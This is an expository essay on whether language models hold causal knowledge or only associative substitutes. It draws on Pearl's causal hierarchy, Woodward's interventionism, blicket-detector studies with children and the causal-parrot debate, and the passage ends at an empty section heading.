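# Do language models hold mechanistic causal knowledge or only associative substitutes for it?

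## What separates causal knowledge from an associative substitute?

Causal knowledge is knowledge of what brings about what. Someone who knows that a switch controls a lamp can predict from the switch's position whether the lamp is on, and can also use the switch to turn it on. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily state causal facts. They name smoking when asked why people get lung cancer, and describe a slider pressing two rows of teeth together when asked how a zipper closes. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether such answers come from causal knowledge or only from learned associations.

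A causal model represents which variables directly influence which others, and how, so that one can derive the effects of actions from it. An associative substitute is anything short of a causal model that gives the same answers in familiar cases, such as a remembered sentence or a co-occurrence. Their answers can differ when somebody acts on the system or asks about an action that no one has described before. Psychologists test children and adults for this difference with devices such as the blicket detector, a machine that switches on when certain objects sit on it, and researchers now give language models similar tests.

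### Seeing and doing

Two variables are associated when learning the value of one changes the probability of the other, whether or not either affects the other. *Causal Learning* (Gopnik, 2024) gives the example of nicotine-stained fingers. People with yellow fingers get more lung cancer, so the stains help predict the disease. Washing them off doesn't change the risk, but quitting smoking lowers it, because smoking causes both the stains and the cancer. Statisticians call it confounding when a third variable creates an association between two others by influencing both.

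A small example puts numbers on it. Suppose a hidden cause Z is present half the time. When Z is present, X and Y each occur with probability 0.9, independently of one another, and when Z is absent each occurs with probability 0.1. X has no effect on Y. Someone who merely watches, and sees X occur, can reason back to Z, which is now present with probability 0.9. Hence

P(Y | X) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

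When X fails to occur, the same reasoning gives Y a probability of only 0.18, so the association is strong. Now let somebody toss a coin and force X to occur whenever it lands heads. X no longer carries any news about Z, which keeps its original probability of one half:

P(Y | do(X)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The expression do(X) stands for an intervention, which sets X from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Suppose X does not affect Y, but observing X raises the probability of Y sharply, to 0.82. Setting X would leave the probability of Y unchanged. A system that had learned only the association would answer 0.82 in both cases and be badly wrong about the intervention.

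More observation would not correct it. In another world with no Z, X could really raise the probability of Y from 0.18 to 0.82. If X occurs half the time there too, the joint frequencies of X and Y are identical in the two worlds, but in the second world P(Y | do(X)) is 0.82. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* makes the same point with two sets of linear equations that imply the same correlations among three variables but different results when someone changes one of them. An experiment would show which of two such models is right, and outside knowledge of how X comes about might too.

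### Structural causal models and Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the best-known formal treatment of this difference. Its central object is the structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define one by four ingredients: background variables that factors outside the model determine, the variables the model is about, one function for each of the latter, and a probability distribution over the background. Each function has the form

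vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes (its "parents") and uᵢ for the background factors, or noise, that bear on it. Drawing an arrow from every direct cause to its effect turns the equations into a directed graph. In the example above, arrows run from Z to X and from Z to Y, and X does not appear in the equation for Y.

An intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X. The procedure assumes that each equation describes a separate mechanism that someone could change without changing the others.

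Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels according to what it takes to answer them.

| Level | Activity | Question in the example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Seeing | X has occurred. How likely is Y? | 0.82 |
| 2. Intervention | Doing | Someone makes X occur. How likely is Y? | 0.5 |
| 3. Counterfactual | Imagining | X and Y both occurred. Would Y have occurred without X? | Yes, for certain |

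The third answer requires the equations themselves, because one has to hold fixed whatever was true on that particular occasion and then rerun them with X changed. Experiments alone do not supply it because, as *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* points out, nobody can take patients who have already had a drug and see how they would have fared without it. The note illustrates the step from the first level to the second with a shop's sales data. The data show that people who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, but they cannot show what happens if the shop doubles its price, since customers will respond to the change.

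Relying on the wrong level can reverse a decision. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the others. Among patients who take the drug, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die. If everyone took it, 25% of the population would live, compared with 40% if no one did. Yet in the records 74% of treated patients live, against 32% of untreated ones, because doctors mostly treated people who were likely to survive anyway. At the third level, one can calculate that the drug would have saved about 2% of the untreated patients who died.

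The same authors prove that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost all", data from one level leave some questions at the higher levels open. The theorem applies to data without added assumptions. With assumptions such as a partly known causal graph, an observer can sometimes work out the effect of an action from observations, and much of the statistics of causal inference consists of doing so.

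Philosophers dispute the line between the upper two levels. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) recounts Tim Maudlin's objection that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning, and Pearl's reply that the levels still differ sharply in a technical sense. This dispute matters little to the debate over language models, which is about the lower line, between seeing and doing. *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of the main frameworks, describes a decision-theoretic approach that preserves this lower line even without counterfactuals or structural equations, by distinguishing observed actions from hypothetical ones.

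### Knowing what would change

Pearl's apparatus shows what follows from a causal model, but not what someone must grasp to have causal knowledge. The most influential account of that comes from the philosopher James Woodward. In *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, Woodward (2007) proposes that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y in some circumstances, and that knowing X causes Y means knowing something about what would happen under such interventions.

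An intervention on X to test whether X causes Y must take complete control of X, so that the usual causes of X no longer affect it. Any effect it has on Y must go through X, unlike the placebo effect in a badly designed drug trial. It must not share a cause with Y, and it must leave Y's other causes unchanged. Woodward's standard example is the barometer. Air pressure drives both the needle and the storm, so lowering the pressure changes both and doesn't show whether the needle affects the storm. Setting the needle with a random device is a proper intervention, and it doesn't affect the storm. An intervention need not be a human action, since a natural event can meet these conditions. A doctor's choice of whom to treat fails to meet them if the doctor picks the healthier patients.

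Critics call the account circular because it defines causation in terms of intervention, which is itself a kind of causation. Woodward grants that it does not reduce causation to anything simpler. He replies that one can check whether something is an intervention on X without already knowing whether X affects Y, and that experiments would otherwise be impossible. The circularity matters little when the account is used to test for knowledge. The account also leaves open how the knowledge was acquired. A person who concludes from survey data that smoking causes cancer has run no experiment, but is committed to claims about what an experiment would find.

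*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) applies the criterion to neural networks. On its account, a network tracks something causally only if it represents how probabilities depend on do(X = x), not just how they depend on observing x. The paper doesn't develop the idea, but most tests of language models apply this standard in practice.

Knowing that X causes Y is less than knowing how. A randomized trial can establish that a drug cures people while leaving its mechanism, the parts and interactions through which it works, entirely obscure. Woodward treats knowledge of the mechanism as more of the same kind of knowledge at a finer grain: how the cause affects the intermediate steps, and how those affect the outcome. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, adds that the parts must be independently changeable, and illustrates this with a block sliding down a slope. Its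 acceleration is

a = g sin φ − μg cos φ,

with g the strength of gravity, φ the angle of the slope and μ the friction between the surfaces. Greasing the slope changes μ and leaves the gravity term alone. Anyone who knows both parts can therefore predict the greased slope without having seen one. A person who had only memorized sliding times on dry slopes could not.

The bacterium *E. coli* makes enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present. According to the accepted model, a repressor protein normally blocks the relevant genes, and a product of lactose disables the repressor. The model predicts that a mutant without a working repressor will make the enzymes all the time, even without lactose, and this is what happens. If lactose switched the genes on directly, the mutation should not have that effect. Both explanations predict that lactose leads to enzyme production, so distinguishing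 them requires an intervention on a part of the mechanism. Weinberger (2017) concludes that knowing the steps between X and Y tells us under what conditions X will continue to cause Y.

Causal knowledge is a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) compares Hooke's law for a spring, which fails when the spring stretches too far, with Newton's law of gravitation, which holds over an enormous range of masses and distances. Both are causal, but Newton's law supports far more predictions. Causal knowledge can also be local. Gopnik notes that other animals seem to learn causes only in particular contexts that matter to them, and mainly as effects of their own actions. People's causal knowledge is uneven too. A cyclist may have a good causal model of the brakes but know only a phrase about how a vaccine works. Asking whether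 a language model has causal knowledge therefore requires specifying what the knowledge is about and over which changes it should hold.

### The substitutes, and what would expose them

A correct answer to a familiar question is weak evidence because several cheaper things produce it.

| Substitute | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A remembered causal statement | The sentence "smoking causes lung cancer" | A question about an intermediate step, or an altered case in which the statement no longer holds |
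| A co-occurrence | Falling barometers go with storms | An intervention on the variable that is not a cause, such as forcing the needle down |
| A rule of thumb that tracks the cause | "Whatever touched it moved it" | A case where the rule points one way and the causal structure another |

Woodward describes an associative substitute of this kind in apes and monkeys. When food was placed inside a transparent tube, the animals often pushed it out with a stick. But they also tried floppy tape, and sticks too short to reach the food even when a long enough one was available, as if they were following a rule that any contact between tool and food would move the food. Following this rule looked the same as understanding the tube only when an animal happened to use a suitable stick.

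Researchers usually test for remembered answers by altering a familiar problem. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives an example from research on reasoning about other minds. In the standard puzzle, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. In 2023, Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5, now a very old model, often still answered that the person expected chocolate. Later work found that many such errors disappeared when researchers stated explicitly that a person can see through a transparent bag. Failing an altered problem therefore shows that a model is missing something, but researchers may need a second experiment to identify what it is.

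A model can use the meanings of variable names as a shortcut in place of causal reasoning. In a pilot demonstration for *The Illusion of Causality in LLMs*, Akiba (2026) gave a single language model the same numerical evidence with either meaningful labels or arbitrary codes. The model reliably picked the right causal structure when the labels were meaningful, but with codes it often picked a wrong one or wavered, especially where the raw associations were misleading. Doing better with meaningful labels is not itself a fault, since they carry information that any sensible reasoner would use. The failure with codes suggests that the model relied on the labels, provided the numbers were enough to determine the causal structure.

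People get much of their causal knowledge by being told, and *Causality in the human niche* (2025) points out that a trusted teacher's description can be just as useful as direct experience. Testimony becomes causal knowledge when the learner can apply it to an action the teacher never mentioned. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models can do this or only repeat causal statements.

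### Weights, prompt and written reasoning

Developers train a language model by adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well across a very large body of text. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. For many recent models, they also reward writing out intermediate steps before answering.

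Causal information can therefore enter an answer at three points, which experiments often fail to distinguish. One is training, which stores some of it in the model's weights. Training text contains many reports of experiments, and *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) stresses that sentences of the form "clamping this variable breaks that correlation" are already claims about interventions. A model trained on such sentences has had more than passive observations to learn from, so the hierarchy theorem alone does not rule out that it knows the effects of actions.

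Other information comes from the prompt, the text a user supplies. If the prompt lists twenty trials of an invented machine, the weights cannot contain the answer, so the model has to infer it. Tasks that rely on the prompt still differ in what they require. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three: finding a causal relation that a text already states or implies, predicting what an action would do, and saying what would have happened otherwise. A model that reads "the drug lowered her fever" and then reports what lowered the fever has shown only reading comprehension.

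Finally, a model can work the answer out in writing. In the Z example, it may write out the graph, delete the arrow into X and compute 0.5. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), a position paper, argues that this is only token prediction over a longer text and involves no structural model. It cites sharp drops in accuracy when researchers rename the variables or use unfamiliar graphs. Those drops, where they occur, are good evidence for its view. The appeal to token prediction is weaker, since a student solving the problem on paper also writes one symbol after another. If the written steps delete the right arrow in new graphs, whatever the variables are called, they function as a causal model for those problems. The ability may still be fragile, because it can disappear when the model has to answer at once or when nothing in the question indicates that the procedure applies.

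The barometer is a stock example in the literature on causation, so a model's correct answer that moving the needle by hand won't cause a storm may simply be stored in its weights. A version with the same causal structure but invented names and a table of readings tests inference from the prompt. Allowing or forbidding written steps also changes what is being tested.

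## How do psychologists test whether a person has causal knowledge?

Psychologists also find it hard to tell whether a person has causal knowledge or only an association. An adult who says that a switch turns on a lamp may only be repeating something familiar, and a four-year-old often cannot put a causal hypothesis into words. Psychologists therefore usually build a device that nobody has seen before, show the participant a few events, and ask a question that someone with a causal model would answer differently from someone who had only learned an association.

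### Blickets

Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the blicket detector, a machine that lights up and plays music in response to certain objects, in *Detecting blickets* (2000). An experimenter showed children aged two, three and four that an object called a "blicket" activated the machine, then tried other objects and asked which were blickets. In another task, the children heard the names first and had to predict which objects would work. Color and shape were sometimes misleading. Even the youngest children sometimes named an object by its causal power rather than its appearance, and sometimes used the name to predict the power. Appearance still mattered, since they sometimes misremembered similar-looking objects as having had the same effect.

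The study also included objects that were associated with the machine lighting up but did not cause it. Children rarely called these blickets, so they did not think the word meant any object that was nearby when the light came on. But a subtler kind of associative learning could still explain the results, one in which each object on the machine gains associative strength when the light comes on and loses it when the light stays off.

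### Backwards blocking

To test this possibility, Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik designed a task in which the important evidence about an object comes from a trial in which it is absent. In the 2004 experiments, which Sobel (2011) revisited, three- and four-year-olds saw objects A and B switch the machine on together. The experimenter then put A on the machine alone, and the machine switched on in some trials but not in others. The experimenter then asked the children whether B was a blicket.

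Suppose that each object has a 1/3 chance of being a blicket, independently of the others, and that the machine follows a disjunctive rule, switching on if and only if at least one blicket is on it. There are four possibilities.

| Which objects are blickets | At the start | After A and B work together | After A also works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4/9 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 2/9 | 2/5 | 2/3 |
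| Only B | 2/9 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Both | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| **Probability that B is a blicket** | **1/3** | **3/5** | **1/3** |

The joint trial rules out the possibility that neither A nor B is a blicket, which raises B's probability of being one to 0.6. If A then works alone, it fully accounts for the earlier success, and B's probability falls back to its starting value. Psychologists call this drop backwards blocking. If A instead fails alone, the only remaining possibility is that B is a blicket and A is not.

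The standard associative theory gives a different result. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that after each trial, the associative strength V of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = r(λ − ΣV),

where r is a learning rate, λ is 1 if the effect occurred and 0 if it did not, and ΣV is the total strength of the cues present. The term in brackets measures surprise. Suppose r is 0.3 and both strengths start at zero. After A and B work together, each has a strength of 0.3. If A then works alone, its strength rises to 0.51, and if A fails, it falls to 0.21. B was absent, so its strength stays at 0.3 either way. Yet children generally drew both inferences, treating B as a blicket when A had failed and being less inclined to do so when A had worked, with some differences between the two ages.

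The rule does explain blocking in the forward order. If A has already been paired with the effect many times, the effect is no surprise when B is added, so B gains no associative strength. The rule fails only to explain how people reassess an absent cue. In 1994 Linda Van Hamme and Edward Wasserman fixed this by proposing a negative learning rate for cues that are absent but expected. With a rate of −0.15 in the example above, B's strength falls to about 0.20 when A alone produces the effect and rises to about 0.35 when A fails to produce it. Both changes go in the right direction, so backwards blocking by itself does not refute every associative theory.

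The Bayesian calculation also predicts that B's probability will fall more when blickets are rare. If p is the proportion of objects that are blickets, B's probability is 1/(2 − p) after the joint trial and returns to p once A works alone. It therefore falls from 0.55 to 0.17 if one object in six is a blicket, but only from 0.86 to 0.83 if five in six are. Sobel and colleagues tested this by first showing children, with a set of identical blocks, that blickets were either rare or common. Four-year-olds' answers about B depended on which they had seen, but three-year-olds' did not. The causal account explains the four-year-olds' answers with the same calculation as before. An associative account could explain them by adding another assumption, that strength spreads between blocks that look alike, which would give B more initial strength when blickets are common.

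### Learning a structure from interventions

In blicket experiments, the learner knows the effect in advance and only has to decide which objects produce it. Often people also have to find out which of two events caused the other. *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions* (Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour, 2007) studied this with an electronic toy that had a switch and two interlocking gears. With both gears in place, flipping the switch always made them spin at the same moment. A hidden control determined which of four causal structures produced the movement.

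| Structure | Switch on with gear A removed | Switch on with gear B removed |
|---|---|---|
| The switch drives A, and A drives B | B stays still | A spins |
| The switch drives B, and B drives A | B spins | A stays still |
| The switch drives each gear separately | B spins | A spins |
| Neither gear spins without the other | B stays still | A stays still |

The experimenter removed gears only while the switch was off, so nobody saw a moving gear stop because its neighbor was gone. To identify the structure, a child had to combine what the experimenter did to the switch and the gears with what happened afterwards. The underlying idea, which the study calls the conditional intervention principle, is close to Woodward's criterion for causation, with all other variables held fixed.

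Seventy children between three and a half and five and a half took part in the main experiment, 54 of them in the test conditions. These 54 each chose among three pictures of how the toy might work, because pilot tests suggested that four were too many to keep in mind. Between 65% and 86% chose correctly, depending on the structure and the alternatives, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The simple rule that spinning gears push and still gears don't would have failed for the last two structures in the table. Those two structures also conflict with how real gears work, but children did as well on them as on the others, so the children were probably not relying on what they knew about gears.

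The remaining 16 children saw the same events with the toy turned around to hide the switch, so they could not tell whether a gear was still because the switch was off. Six and eight of the 16 chose the matching picture on the two trials, which was not significantly better than chance, compared with 15 and 17 of the 20 children who could see the switch. This control is the best evidence in the study that children used the interventions and not just how the gears looked. With so few children, it could have missed a modest preference, and half of them chose the "neither without the other" picture each time.

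Schulz and colleagues also tested the reverse inference. They told 16 children how the toy worked and asked what each gear would do on its own. For each structure, about half the children predicted both gears correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, although the result for separately driven gears fell just short of statistical significance. Two children got all four structures right, which is far more than guessing would produce, but most of the children could not apply the knowledge consistently.

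A third experiment let 40 children play with the toy. Six of the 12 who played alone and 22 of the 28 who played in pairs tried a single gear in both positions, which gave them the evidence needed to work out the structure. When one gear drove the other, only seven of the 18 children with this evidence chose the correct picture. Ten still decided that the gears moved separately, possibly because the two gears looked identical.

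Preschoolers may come across informative evidence by accident, since the same children also rolled the gears along the table and wore them as finger puppets. Older children seem to look for it. In *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* (2016), children aged five to eight intervened freely on a system of three variables, in which either one variable caused the other two or all three formed one of two causal chains. By age six or seven, children could use their own interventions to identify a chain. Interventions became more informative with age, and children whose interventions were more informative were more likely to find the right structure.

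### Predicting an action after only watching

In all of these experiments, someone intervenes during learning, so a learner might succeed with two separate sets of associations, one between events and another between actions and their results. *Doing After Seeing* (Meder, Hagmayer and Waldmann, 2005) notes that associative theories traditionally make this division. They use classical conditioning to explain learning from observation and instrumental conditioning to explain learning from the outcomes of actions, but they do not explain how a learner could use knowledge gained from observation to predict the results of actions, or the reverse.

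Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, tested whether people distinguish between an event that merely occurs and one that someone causes. In four experiments, with both deterministic and probabilistic data, people learned about a system only by observing it. They then predicted what would follow if an event in the system had merely occurred, and what would follow if someone had made it occur. Their predictions differed between the two cases, and also depended on the system's structure and the strength of its causal links.

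In the earlier example of a common cause Z, the probability of Y was 0.82 after seeing X and 0.5 after forcing it. If Z had a weaker influence, raising the probabilities of X and Y only from 0.3 to 0.7, the probability of Y would be 0.58 after seeing X and still 0.5 after forcing it. *Beyond the Information Given* (Waldmann, Hagmayer and Blaisdell, 2006) argues that people who knew only covariations could not distinguish seeing from doing, or a causal relation from a spurious one.

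Of all the human experiments, these come closest to testing the distinction between Pearl's first two levels. They are weaker evidence about how people discover a causal structure, because the participants used observation to learn how strong the links within a causal model were, not which model was right.

### Learning what kind of rule applies

People also form beliefs, called overhypotheses, about what kinds of causal rules to expect in a domain, as opposed to which particular objects are causes. For example, someone who has learned that a microwave needs both a plugged-in cord and a pressed button will check the cord as well as the play button when a new speaker is silent. *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) compared how readily children and adults learn overhypotheses.

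The experiment contrasted the disjunctive rule with a conjunctive one, under which the machine needs two blickets at once. In the conjunctive condition, participants saw objects A, B and C each fail alone, and then saw A and C work together. In the disjunctive condition, A and C each worked alone. All participants then saw the same trials with new objects. D failed three times alone, E failed once alone, and D and F worked twice together. Only F is a blicket under the disjunctive rule, but under the conjunctive rule D must be one too, and E may or may not be.

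After conjunctive training, 16 four-year-olds called D a blicket in 66% of their judgments, while 83 undergraduates did so in 24% of theirs. After disjunctive training, children and adults gave similar answers. The first result could be explained by association, because D had been on the machine when it lit up and E never had. A second experiment, with 74 children and 82 adults, ruled out this explanation by adding a trial in which all three objects together lit up the machine, so that D and E had each been present for equal numbers of successes and failures. In the conjunctive condition, 92% of the 25 children still called D a blicket, and 68% called E one. Of the 28 adults, 25% called D a blicket.

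To check whether children were simply more willing than adults to use an unfamiliar word, Lucas and colleagues asked participants which objects they would use to turn the machine on. After conjunctive training, 21 of 25 children chose more than one object, and after disjunctive training none did. Among adults with conjunctive training, 18 of 28 chose a single object, although they had watched single objects fail. A further experiment replaced the machine with a toy bear that sneezed near certain "tulver flowers". None of its 27 adult participants identified the flower corresponding to D, so the adults' preference was not limited to machines or to the word "blicket".

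The study explains the difference by what each group believed beforehand. In its Bayesian model, the probability that n blickets switch the machine on is

P(on | n) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(n − b))),

where b sets roughly how many blickets it takes and g sets how reliable the machine is. The adults' answers fit a prior for b with mean 0.2 and variance 0.05, a near certainty that one blicket is enough. The children's fit a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 1.9, which leaves plenty of room for a rule requiring two. The model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.93. Another explanation fits equally well: children may have similar expectations to adults but try out unlikely hypotheses more readily. On either explanation adults have causal models, and fail here because they hold on to a usually sensible one. A wrong answer on a conjunctive problem is therefore not a sign of merely associative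 thinking.

In *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017) used the same procedure to test 266 children and adolescents aged six to fourteen. They combined the results with the earlier data on four-year-olds and adults, so the figures for those two groups are not a new replication. After conjunctive training, the proportion who called D a blicket was 92% at age four, 56% at six to seven, 60% at nine to eleven, 28% at twelve to fourteen and 25% among adults. The decline does not extend to every topic. When participants had to explain why dolls avoided a toy, and the evidence pointed to the toy rather than the doll's character, adolescents accepted the toy as the explanation more often than six-year-olds or adults did.

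Adults do better when they can run their own tests. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 306 adults an online version with four objects, exactly two of which were causes. One group chose which combinations to try, and a second group watched those tests and their results. Under the conjunctive rule, 69% of the people who chose their own tests identified both causes and nothing else, compared with 45% of those who watched. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% succeeded. The watchers had the same evidence as the people they were paired with, so choosing tests must have helped people use the evidence as well as obtain it. Conjunctive rules still took more tests, because a success with two objects on the machine doesn't show whether one would have been enough.

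This study measured progress by information gain, which is how much a test reduces uncertainty. Any set of the four objects could be the causes and either rule could apply, so a participant who does not know how many causes there are starts with 2⁴ × 2 = 32 hypotheses, or five bits of uncertainty. A test that leaves N′ of N hypotheses gains log₂(N/N′) bits, so eliminating half of them gains one bit. Unlike participants in the older experiments, those in this study also had to choose between two stated rules at the end, so comparisons with the earlier adult results are only approximate.

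### Adapting the tests for a language model

Children know nothing about the blicket detector when they first see it, but a language model has probably read many of the papers about it, including their conclusions. Samiei and colleagues called their causes "nexioms" for this reason, and they excluded four people who had done such a task before. A new word helps, but objects on a machine that lights up are easy to recognize whatever they are called. Recall is less likely to help if the story changes too, as it did with the sneezing bear.

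Tests also need to vary the rules. Conjunctive and disjunctive rules both appear throughout the published work, and if a prompt offers the two as options, the subject only has to choose between them instead of discovering the rule. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Amigo AI, added machines that respond to the order of the objects, machines that work only some of the time, and machines whose rule changes partway through. If the rule changes without warning, an answer that was correct earlier becomes wrong, and the subject has to consider a kind of rule that the instructions never mentioned.

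Replacing objects with text makes a causal test easier in some ways and harder in others. A written record names each object and reports each outcome, so the reader does not have to notice what matters. It also keeps every trial in view, whereas Lucas and colleagues suspected that some children in their study had forgotten what they saw at the beginning. But a reader cannot see two gears touch. The fairest way to compare people with language models is to give people the written version too, as Samiei and colleagues did.

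Some of the original controls can be used with language models almost unchanged. An experimenter can leave the position of the switch out of a description of the gear toy, just as Schulz and colleagues hid it from the children. The model should then answer that the evidence does not settle the structure. If it confidently picks the same structure as before, it was not using the interventions. The experimenter can ask which objects to put on the machine, as well as which ones are blickets, so that the result does not depend only on how the model uses the word "blicket."

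Percentages measure different things for children and for a language model, though. When 92% of children call D a blicket, 23 out of 25 individuals have reached that conclusion. When one model does so in 92% of runs, the percentage measures how consistently that model answers, and it may change with the wording of the prompt.

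## Can a model that learned from text know causes, or only repeat what is said of them?

Some researchers think such tests are hardly needed. They argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot have acquired causal knowledge, so its correct answers must repeat what people have written. The argument starts from a theorem about what can be learned from observation alone. Most of the dispute is over whether learning from text counts as observation in the theorem's sense.

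### What observation leaves open

The causal hierarchy theorem, by Bareinboim and colleagues, concerns Pearl's levels. For the step from observation to intervention, it holds without exception. Given any structural causal model, another model fits the same observations but predicts a different result for at least one intervention. If the variables are statistically dependent, the second model can have a single hidden cause affect them all, with none influencing another. If they are independent, the second model can include an influence between them that doesn't show up in the observations.

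A medical example, adapted from theirs, shows how well a dependence can hide. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of patient.

| Kind of patient | Gets the treatment? | What happens | What would happen with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Dies | Dies |
| B | Yes | Recovers | Recovers |
| C | No | Recovers | Recovers |
| D | No | Dies | Recovers |

Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated, so the records show no association between treatment and recovery. They would look the same if the treatment were useless. But treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, because patients of kind D need the treatment and never get it.

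*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) calculates how much information observation can leave out. One of the paper's systems works like a set of 21 lamps. A main lamp is on half the time, and ten front-row lamps copy it. Each of ten back-row lamps lights up only if the main lamp and all the front-row lamps wired to it are on. Whatever the wiring, an observer sees either all 21 lamps on or all 21 off. But if someone holds one front-row lamp off, the back-row lamps wired to it stay dark while the others still follow the main lamp.

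There are 100 possible wires, so 2¹⁰⁰ different wirings fit the observations. If somebody wired the lamps at random, an observer would have at most one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of predicting all the interventions correctly, however long they watched. Ten experiments, one for each front-row lamp, would be enough to predict them all, and so would a written list of which wires exist. Emadi also proves more generally that if every combination of values can occur and no hidden cause affects two variables, knowing the causal graph closes nearly the whole gap between observation and intervention.

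Other assumptions can also make it possible to learn a system's causal structure from observation alone. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, mention the case where all effects are linear, the noise does not follow a bell curve, and there are no hidden common causes. It is difficult to know whether a system meets these conditions. Ibeling and Icard also prove that data could not verify any assumption strong enough to justify, in general, inferring counterfactuals from experiments.

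### Causal parrots and imitation engines

Training text is full of statements like the ones on that sheet of paper. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a loophole in the theorem. In one of its examples, chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes are correlated across countries, plausibly because national wealth drives both. A model could learn this from a sentence that states it, though not from the chocolate and prize figures alone. The paper formalizes the idea as a "meta" causal model, whose variables are facts about the causal structure of another system. Observing those variables is then enough to answer questions about interventions on that system.

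Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the relevant fact was in its training text and repeating it reduced the training error. They call such a model a causal parrot because it has learned correlations among causal facts without learning about the causes.

The fact that a model's answers come from text is a weak objection to its having causal knowledge. Zečević and colleagues contrast looking up the effect of altitude on temperature with inferring it from measurements, and suggest that only the inference amounts to understanding. By that standard, few people understand that smoking causes cancer, since most learned it from others. Under their own, more lenient definition, a system is causal with respect to a question if it gives the right answer about the intervention, wherever the answer came from. The more interesting part of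 their conjecture, which researchers can test, is that models answer correctly only when the relevant facts are recorded in the text they learned from.

Zečević and colleagues tested GPT-3, two other models of its generation (Luminous and OPT) and later GPT-4. One set of 20 questions stated a chain, such as "A causes B" and "B causes C", and asked whether one variable caused another. GPT-3 got 45% right, Luminous 50%, OPT 20% and GPT-4 100%. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 also got every question right in a set that included invented nouns such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Nobody has written about what a Quab causes, so this result is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the conjecture. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 had trained on an earlier version of their questions, but could not prove it. Chains are also a weak test of causal knowledge, because a reader can get them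 right with a rule about the word "causes", just as one can conclude from "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C" that A is taller than C.

Their best evidence for the parrot view comes from a different experiment, in which they asked GPT-3 about every pair of variables in six published causal graphs, using five wordings. The graph implied by GPT-3's answers sometimes changed markedly with the wording. We would expect this if the answers depended on phrases in the training text, but it is hard to explain if GPT-3 had a stable causal model of the domain.

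If models only repeat causal statements, we might also expect them to handle statements from their training text better than new ones. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, tested this on conclusions from medical abstracts. The models had to say whether each sentence claimed a direct cause, a conditional one, a correlation or no relationship. The six models that had trained on the older sentences did no better on those than on sentences published later. All six scored about 25% or less, no better than guessing among the four options. They conclude that the models lack a structured representation of causes. But these models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and the task was to classify the wording of a claim. A model that does equally badly on old and new sentences may just be unable to do the task, in which case the comparison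 provides little evidence about its memory or its knowledge of causes.

Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik make a related argument that language models are imitation engines, which pass on what people have already discovered, much as writing and libraries do. Children, by contrast, discover new things by acting on the world. On this view, models may hold a great deal of causal information and even apply it sensibly, but the view predicts that they will fail to find a causal structure that nobody has described. Only an unfamiliar system can test that prediction, so scores on questions about familiar topics such as smoking or altitude do not bear on it.

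Others argue from how models work, and reach opposite conclusions. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model only samples from learned associations between tokens, and that asking it to think step by step only prompts it to write in a style that tends to accompany correct answers. *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) argues that training on enormously varied text resembles the experimental method, because the model compares many contexts and learns which changes in the preceding words make a difference to the next word.

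A storm is likely to follow in a story where a barometer needle falls by itself, but not in one where a child pushes it down. Predicting text well therefore requires some sensitivity to the difference between seeing and doing, and Pietsch is right that training can reward this. But the next word depends on what people tend to write, including their mistakes, and some superficial cue may predict it just as well. Pietsch accepts that the learned structure matches the world only if the training text is suitable. Next-word prediction is therefore compatible with either a causal model or an associative substitute, and Floridi and colleagues' description of the process would be true of both.

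### Learning to experiment by watching

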